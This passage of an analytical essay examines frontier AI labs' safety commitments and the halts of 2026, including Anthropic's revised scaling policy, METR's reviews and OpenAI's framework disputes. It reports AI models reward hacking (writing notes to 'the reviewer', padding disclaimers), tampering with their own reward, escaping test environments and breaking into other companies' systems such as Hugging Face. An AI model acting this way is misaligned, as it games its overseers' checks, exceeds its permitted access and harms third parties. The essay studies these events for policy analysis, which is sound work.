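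But Anthropic dropped the pledge instead of using that clause, so it did not have to establish that a competitor was less careful. Karnofsky considered writing the new policy and holding it back until the company had to invoke the clause. He thought waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but he preferred to change the policy sooner, partly because teams needed to know which safety goals to work on.

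The critics seem right that Anthropic made a promise, in the ordinary sense of the word, and broke it. The company described its policy that way for more than two years, and the exceptions were much less prominent than the pledge. Even so, keeping the pledge would not necessarily have been better. GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to view the change more favorably on closer reading. It considered three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and later use its escape clause, or drop the pledge openly and add other measures. GovAI preferred the third. It had already thought a pause unlikely, and it feared that the escape clause would give the company a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

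Anthropic also lost some trust by being candid about the change. If Habryka's account is typical, many of the employees whose behaviour the pledge was meant to influence had believed it. GovAI warned that some observers would have less confidence in Anthropic's new promises, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

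Eight months later, Mowshowitz (2026) assessed the company more broadly in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credited it with taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considered that culture inadequate. He wrote that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the moment requires.

### The replacements

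Anthropic split the old policy's functions among several documents. Its recommendations for the whole industry describe what would keep the risk low, but the company doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's own safety goals, and Risk Reports assess how dangerous its current models are.

The first Roadmap included plans to start unconventional security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development work, and have AI search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with every full-time employee and publishes a redacted version. It can change the goals, but promises to try not to lower them simply because it is failing to reach them. When Karnofsky's group chose the goals, it asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought the work was feasible. It also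 tried to imagine circumstances in which the company would regret the commitment.

Missing a Roadmap goal doesn't delay anything, so the Roadmap has to rely on embarrassment to motivate the company. In the worked example, moving engineers to the filter cost Larkfield $100 million of other work. Without the threat of a halt, the move would pay off only if avoiding a bad grade were worth more than $100 million to the company. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's staff discussed whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old pledge. He was fairly optimistic but called the question open. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could strengthen the Roadmap cheaply by promising a minimum number of staff or amount of money for each goal.

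In a Risk Report, Anthropic must describe the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It may later depart from the safeguards it has described, but must then track and report noteworthy changes. If it decides to continue partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain that comparison and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties make it harder to continue quietly, but they don't otherwise make it harder to continue.

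The policy's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A and apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
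| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue this | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, available to Anthropic at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the pledge, and thought it likely enough to prepare for. The first promise also gives staff only a weak incentive to finish the safety work, because the halt ends either when they finish or when a competitor catches up, which may not take long. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions, and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small.

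### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in situations Appendix A doesn't cover. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic thus promises only to consider a pause, in wording that resembles the "may consider" language Stelling and colleagues had criticised in other companies' frameworks.

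Most of the other important changes concern thresholds. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for worse chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since version 3.3, in May, a model must be able to replace scarce human experts, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic says this better reflects the danger it has in mind. The new threshold also looks harder to cross.

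The research-automation threshold changed twice. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 sets two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over a long period without such help. AI must also plausibly account for much of that change, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

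Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which together give a ninefold improvement. To double that rate, the company would have to achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year.

In July, Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI's help only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. AI would be doing much of the work in that case, but Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, not just heavy use of AI. That distinction is reasonable, but these revisions weaken the claim that thresholds had been hard to apply because of the threat of a halt. Anthropic no longer faced that threat, and it still had to redefine this threshold twice in four months. It admits that the threshold has been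 difficult to define. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

### The Roadmap's record

Anthropic moves Roadmap goals to a public archive once it has completed or meaningfully modified them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one clear success. In February 2026 the company set out to become better at finding jailbreaks of its weapons filter than the combined participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. It was moderately confident it could do this by 1 January 2027, and finished on 6 October 2026. To check, it compared an automated attack system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filter between April and September.

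The goal fits Karnofsky's rule well, since Anthropic wasn't sure of reaching it and did so twelve weeks early. This doesn't show that publishing the goal made the difference. A company that sells a model protected by filters has its own reasons to automate such testing, and AI systems became much better at it during the year. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the goal. A goal that needed the same engineers as a launch would be a better test, particularly if the company were about to miss it.

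EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the Roadmap of 19 October also added a goal, which is to produce proposals on how fast AI research should proceed. Anthropic can reach that goal by publishing a document, whatever happens to the pace of its own work.

### Risk Reports and METR's reviews

The second part of the new policy has produced more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument on misalignment is a series of separate claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Critics can therefore challenge each claim separately, which would be hard if the report only stated that the risk is acceptable.

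Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low in July, but they based that guess mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

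METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but didn't use it, and made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved part of its method after hearing from Anthropic, but kept its conclusions.

The findings raise doubts about Anthropic's approach. If the models were safe in July mainly because they weren't capable enough to be very dangerous, that reason weakens with each new model. Under a halt commitment, such a finding could have become a reason to wait for better monitoring. The present policy doesn't require Anthropic to answer a reviewer's criticism, let alone fix the problem before training or using another model. The review also appeared more than three months after 15 July, when the report's coverage ended, so it could embarrass the company but came too late to affect decisions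 about those models.

METR addressed the question of distortion directly in its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the research-automation threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic had written in August that the leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than two times. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It also thought the public version understated the acceleration.

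Anthropic reported its figure of 1.97 as below the threshold of 2, although the gap was far smaller than the margin of error. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic had manipulated the number. But even without the threat of a halt, the company still faced the temptation to resolve a close call in the convenient direction, or to disclose less than outsiders would like.

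### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the research-automation threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, and noted that Anthropic has kept some of the forecasts behind the decision confidential.

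Under version 2.2, a model able to accelerate research this dramatically would have had to wait for security strong enough to stop theft by states. Anthropic dropped that requirement less than nine months before it declared the threshold met. The current policy instead requires it to carry out the security research, record-keeping, alignment assessments and testing it has listed for this stage, and to publish the results. It had met the testing goal five weeks before the declaration. Later in November it announced that it was holding back the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but the policy does not seem to have required this.

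The declaration is some of the best evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company assesses itself more honestly when the answer can't stop its work. Anthropic made it based on a forecast, without waiting for a model that clearly qualified. But Anthropic was also selling shares, so it had a legal reason to disclose the news. Investors also wouldn't necessarily treat the news as bad, since it meant Anthropic expected its products to improve much faster.

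Neither of the promises in Appendix A is likely to cause a delay soon, although the appendix should also matter more now that Anthropic has met the threshold. The first promise covers a highly capable model that Anthropic has or will imminently have, but it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic is unlikely to find such evidence, because the leading companies are a few months apart. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can show it is safe. METR's reviews suggest that even Anthropic would struggle to show this for its own models.

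The threshold could also make outside review compulsory. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The next report is due by February 2027. But the policy applies the term "highly capable" to individual models, while the November declaration concerned the pace of progress across models, so Anthropic could argue that no model in the report qualifies. METR has been reviewing these reports even though the policy hasn't required it, so the requirement would matter most if Anthropic wanted the reviews to stop.

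## What happened when labs stopped work in 2026?

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Jared Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. Yet over the next nine months, Anthropic stopped or held back parts of its work six times, and OpenAI halted some of its training. No written promise clearly required any of these halts, so they show what companies do when they stop without having set the terms beforehand.

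| Decided by | Stopped | Continued | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming | Required by an earlier promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos | Development; access for selected partners | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Open-ended | Cyber safeguards on any model for general release | Apparently not |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | Testing and repair of those environments | More faults than reviewers could handle | About a month | A new certificate for each repaired environment | Apparently not |
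| OpenAI, July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Runs that passed an individual check | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face | Varied by run | Stronger isolation | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Security work and testing | The break-in, and signs that its model Astra might be at the Critical level | Two weeks; its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | Tougher environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Unclear, because the evidence on Astra was preliminary |
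| Anthropic, August | Cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Lower-risk training | Its models' unauthorised actions during tests | Several weeks; some training still paused on 31 August | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation | Apparently not |
| Anthropic, by November | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Misuse filters below its standard | Open-ended | Better filters | Probably not |
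| Anthropic, by November | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited internal use | Unfinished testing and controls | Temporary | More testing and stronger monitoring | Apparently not |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Other research; sales | Its leaders wanted a higher standard | At least six weeks | Leaders "satisfied" with progress | Apparently not |

Nearly everything known about these halts comes from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. They mostly write that "we" decided, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group started any of the halts.

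### Anthropic's spring halts

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too powerful for public release. The model had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost twenty years, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic held back the release but kept developing the technology, and by summer it had a successor, Mythos 5. Selected partners could use Mythos 5 without safeguards against hacking, while ordinary customers got models such as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block requests for help with attacks.

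The restriction gave Anthropic a commercial reason to build good filters, because it needed them to sell its most capable models widely. No public evidence shows how much this sped up the work. Anthropic may also have lost sole control of the decision, since Axios reports that the Mythos disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

A less visible halt that month reveals more about incentives. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, each made up of a task, its software and a scoring rule. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening in an early version of Mythos in February. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task had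 not mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy.

By spring, Anthropic's staff were building training environments faster than they could check them. They also found that they had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which may teach a model to hide its real thinking. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It asked the environments' builders to spend the time testing and fixing them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after fixing them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

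This halt changed what people did more clearly than any other in 2026. It worked much like a freeze under Google's error budget. The people who had built the training environments couldn't get them back into use until they had fixed them, so nobody had to persuade a research manager to lend staff to the safety team.

Anthropic later tested how much faulty training environments affect a model's behavior. It trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit, then put it in simulated versions of that summer's security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test system and attack other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

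The experiment supports the decision to stop and repair the environments, but it can't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because its eighty bad environments were far more concentrated than they would be in normal training. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use for longer. It doesn't explain why. Reviewers may have made mistakes or been under pressure to keep training going. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

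### The summer break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause model training.

There were three separate halts, all at OpenAI. The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, so it could strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

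OpenAI says the work brought great cost and delays to frontier research, but gives no figure. When it restarted work, it moved safety and alignment projects to the new, more secure systems first. Other researchers had to wait, so they had a reason to help with the move. They might also have tried to get their own projects counted as safety work. OpenAI doesn't report whether either happened.

Some conditions for restarting were clearer than others. A security team can check whether one compromised service would open a path to the internet, but it is much harder to judge when OpenAI would have enough "evidence of alignment" to begin its largest run. OpenAI published no standard for this evidence, so a researcher who wanted the run to start could not have known how much work was left.

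Anthropic's pauses followed within weeks. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems during tests. The company had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and internet access had mistakenly been left open in an outside partner's test environment. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that did allow internet access.

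Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It found it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment, when it needed several. It restarted the evaluations after adding a monitor that blocks escape attempts and moving risky tests to more isolated environments. Outside testers had to commit to similar practices. The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and on 31 August some still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

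Axios noted that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. The incidents changed that, but they are weak evidence that a company will accept a costly halt for safety. Any company whose software had just broken into a stranger's network would have strong legal and commercial reasons to stop running the software until the problem was fixed. Restarting was also feasible, because engineers knew roughly what had gone wrong.

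The employees had argued in their July letter that competition made it too damaging for any one company to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed part of their work without waiting for an agreement. This is consistent with the letter's argument, because the pauses were short and partial and probably overlapped, so neither company lost much ground to the other.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted predictable and verifiable slowdowns, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. The lack of predictability matters most for incentives. Before July, nobody at either company knew the halts were coming, so nobody could have hurried to finish a monitor to avoid them.

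### Anthropic's autumn delays

Amodei's essay of 30 November described three halts that press reports often treated as one. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining by six weeks. In two separate decisions about other new models, it held back general release and limited internal use. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) mistakenly treated the six weeks as a delay to the next model's public release, though that model had not yet been trained.

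Anthropic delayed some releases because it judged that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises strong protection for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The policy might therefore have required part of this hold if the weak classifiers covered those weapons, but Amodei presented the hold as a choice. It is closer than the other autumn halts to the design in Anthropic's first policy, because a product stays off the market until a particular safeguard improves. But the company hasn't said publicly how good the classifiers must become.

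CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Staff could still use the model in limited ways. This is the least visible kind of halt, because no customer is waiting for the product and no competitor can see the delay. It would be useful to know which teams kept access. The limit would have helped safety work if safety researchers could use the model and capabilities researchers couldn't, but it would have slowed both safety and capabilities work if everyone lost access.

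The third halt delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. By Amodei's account, it followed no incident. That makes it the only halt of the year to stop pretraining before anything had visibly gone wrong.

But Anthropic was also under other pressures. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These pressures may explain the timing and tone of the announcement better than they explain the decision itself, which must have come earlier if pretraining was due to start in November. Anthropic had also met its own threshold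 for rapid AI research that month, and a company that expects unusually fast progress has a good reason to improve its security even without outside pressure.

### Did the halts move people to safety work?

Anthropic says its first large transfer of staff began in early April, months before its summer pauses, though September news reports listed the two together. The company's security team had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and staff were using far more autonomous AI agents than the old access controls could handle. The team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen security, which took priority over research where necessary.

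Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, as did the roughly 150 product engineers. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

Those exit criteria worked as safety milestones for individual teams. Engineers who wanted to go back to building features could do so by finishing the security work. Because the halt had already begun, nobody had to guess whether the company would enforce it. In the Larkfield example's terms, p was close to 1. The arrangement was similar to Microsoft's 2002 halt but involved far fewer engineers.

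The results included fewer accounts with standing access to model weights and a default block on outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters. Yet Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Its own security did not contribute to the incidents it reported on 30 July, because the open internet connection was in a partner's system. The teams apparently met criteria that left out a serious danger. This is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described, though an ordinary oversight would have produced the same gap.

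The later transfers look more permanent. Nolan reports that in recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, where they will stay indefinitely. More than 100 others are now moving. Constantin (2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) adds that these include several of the most senior people in charge of improving the models' capabilities.

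The delay in pretraining doesn't explain very well why these people moved to safety work. Dozens had moved over several months, probably before Anthropic chose to postpone pretraining. Their transfer is also indefinite, while the delay lasts six weeks. If the delay were the main cause, the pretraining researchers would presumably go back in January.

More likely, one decision produced both the delay and the reassignment of staff. Anthropic's leaders wanted the next model to meet a higher standard, which took more people and more time. The reassignment could also have caused the delay, since a company that moves more than 100 people, including senior leaders, off the teams that build its models may not be ready to start the next one on schedule. The delay probably still made it easier to move people, because a pretraining researcher can be spared more readily when pretraining isn't about to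 begin, and the colleagues who remain have less reason to resent the loss.

Similarly, in April the decision to strengthen security led to both the transfers and the stop on new features, and neither seems to have caused the other. By contrast, the freeze on training environments changed people's work directly, without moving them to another team.

Internal records could largely settle whether the halt caused the moves to safety. It caused at least some of them if transfer requests from October list the pretraining delay as the reason people were available, but not if the requests came before the new date was set. The numbers also don't include people Anthropic hired into capabilities work in the meantime, and a company can move 100 people to safety and replace them all within a few months.

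Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This also gave researchers who want to start training the next model an incentive to help finish that work. But the incentive began only when staff learned of the delay, and it works only if they know how much progress would be enough.

### What it cost

Anthropic lost several months of work on new features to the April effort, and the release hold has delayed some launches. The company hasn't given a dollar figure for either. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it can keep selling its current models during the pretraining delay. It would lose income afterward, if the next model reaches customers six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

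The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan, and Ortutay reports that they closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. On paper, each co-founder gained about $3.5 billion that day, including $700 million on shares they haven't pledged to give away.

The rise is poor evidence that investors like halts. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and swung widely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before. The essay also contained other news, including a proposal for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. Rumours had also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown, but they could have moved the price in either direction. Some investors may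 have thought six weeks didn't matter much.

The reaction could still affect the next decision about whether to halt. Executives who feared that a halt would sink the share price now have one example in which it didn't, which makes a threat to halt more believable. The example also gives companies a reason to advertise halts that barely affect their business. A longer delay, or the withdrawal of an existing product from sale, would be a much better test of what shareholders will tolerate.

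### What six weeks can achieve

Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are so close together. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Anthropic's rivals have not obviously slowed down in response. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

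Lifland expects the 42-day delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Because research continues during the delay, the pretraining run that starts in January may even benefit from six weeks of discoveries that it would have missed had it started in November.

Both claims can be true, because a six-week pause can hurt a company in a close race and still do almost nothing to delay dangerous AI. This is a problem for halt commitments, since the company bears most of the burden while the public gains very little time.

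The estimate leaves out the work that staff do during the delay, which was Amodei's stated reason for delaying. One hundred people working for six weeks do about twelve years of work. If they make the weights much harder to steal before a more valuable model exists, the delay could be worth far more than three days. But they might have done the same work during pretraining, in which case the delay itself added little. Protecting weights is a stronger reason to delay pretraining than alignment work is, because a thief can take a model as soon as it exists. Much alignment work happens after pretraining, so the delay helps it less.

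Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic gave up anything. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The pause would then be part of a natural cycle, presented as a safety measure. Another commenter thought that someone inside would expose such a public pretence, and a third that Anthropic wouldn't risk its reputation for such a small gain. These arguments are reasonable, but they apply only to an outright lie. Amodei could sincerely believe in the delay even if a shortage of chips or unfinished research would have caused part of it.

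Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its lead to make choices that fit its mission. Mowshowitz replied that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious. The summer pauses fit that last description quite well. The pretraining delay seems more voluntary, although only the company's plans from before November could show how firm the original date was.

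*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) had already described a more demanding pause, in which a company stops all its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and moves staff to alignment and products. If its competitors don't pause in response, it resumes. Anthropic's delay involves similar staff transfers, but it covers only one stage of one model and doesn't depend on what competitors do.

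Irving's design would give competitors a reason to respond, but the company would have to decide what counts as a response, and he warns that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's condition doesn't require that decision, but "satisfied" is even less precise than the "adequate protection" that would have caused an argument at Larkfield. Anthropic has not published a test of the weights' security or the model's alignment that would have to be passed before pretraining starts.

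Publishing every detail could help thieves, but Anthropic could announce a test without describing its defences. For instance, outside experts might have to fail to copy the weights in a fixed number of attempts. Anthropic could also give the standard privately to METR, whose staff already work in its offices, and let them report whether the standard changed before January. Without a step like these, outsiders couldn't tell whether a start on schedule meant that the security work had succeeded or that Anthropic was no longer willing to wait for it.

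## Have developers gone ahead when their own rules told them to wait?

Most of the halts in 2026 went further than any written promise clearly required. In other cases, a company reportedly went ahead even though its written rules seemed to require it to wait. These cases give staff some evidence of whether their company would enforce a halt. Most involve OpenAI, partly because it publishes detailed rules and releases models often. No court or regulator appears to have ruled that any of the companies broke its own rules.

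### Cases from 2022 to 2025

Late in 2022, before any developer had a frontier safety framework, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that approval. He said the safety board did nothing to stop the wider rollout once it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared, it acknowledged that an early version had been used and that the safety board hadn't reviewed it beforehand. OpenAI's directors reportedly heard about the test from an employee rather than from Altman, which added to the distrust behind his brief dismissal in 2023.

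When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, its framework allowed it to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI rated the model medium, so it seems to have followed the rule as written, which required a rating but not a minimum amount of testing.

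Florida's attorney general brought the launch up again in a June 2026 lawsuit. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* lists the allegations that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff. OpenAI responded with a general statement, quoted by Action News Jax, that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards.

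In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety evaluations, on significant new models. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a short safety document. Google described the March release as experimental and said the model had been through its usual safety checks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, but it faced no penalty.

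Elon Musk's xAI promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, promised a final version within three months and missed that deadline. It released Grok 4 in July and the final framework in August. Five days after the Grok 4 launch, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. It also awarded contracts of the same size to three of xAI's rivals.

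Some of the rules have changed since these cases. OpenAI's board committee can delay a release, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish a report on a new model by the day they release it. A three-week gap like Google's could therefore break the law today. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum testing time, so another rushed week of tests might not break it.

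### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so the company's framework barred its release until safeguards were in place, as Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI had safeguards against misuse. Its *Cyber Safety* lists training the model to refuse requests to steal credentials, for example, and using automated monitors to divert suspicious traffic to a weaker model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, claimed that the framework also required precautions in case the model itself deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do, and that OpenAI had launched without them.

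Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the extra precautions applied only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It had found no long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

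Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch.

OpenAI's reading may well be what the framework's drafters intended, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do harm. Its timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI had already written in its November 2025 safety report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future. It had more than two months to fix the wording, but instead published its interpretation on the day it wanted to launch.

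OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but applied the High safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive test for autonomy, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the extra precautions. The misuse safeguards were ready, so applying them took little extra effort, but the autonomy precautions apparently weren't, and requiring them might have delayed the launch.

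California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public record of a fine. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that the company could no longer claim its models lacked autonomy. OpenAI later admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The break-in suggests that the disputed precautions were worth having, but it doesn't prove that the February launch broke the rule, because the models involved were newer and more capable.

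### The rule for Critical models

The Hugging Face break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI should already have stopped development. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

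Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several safety experts thought the models in the break-in had reached it. Johnston thought so on a plain reading, but noted that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. That objection applies only to the first route. OpenAI could have disputed the second by arguing that the attack wasn't entirely new or that the target wasn't well defended. It made neither argument, and told Fortune only that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

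In August, OpenAI did stop some work. Fortune described this as the first time the company had paused AI development over safety, and linked the pause to the Critical rule. But OpenAI applied the rule to Astra, a model it said had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, which implies that others went ahead. At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the rule.

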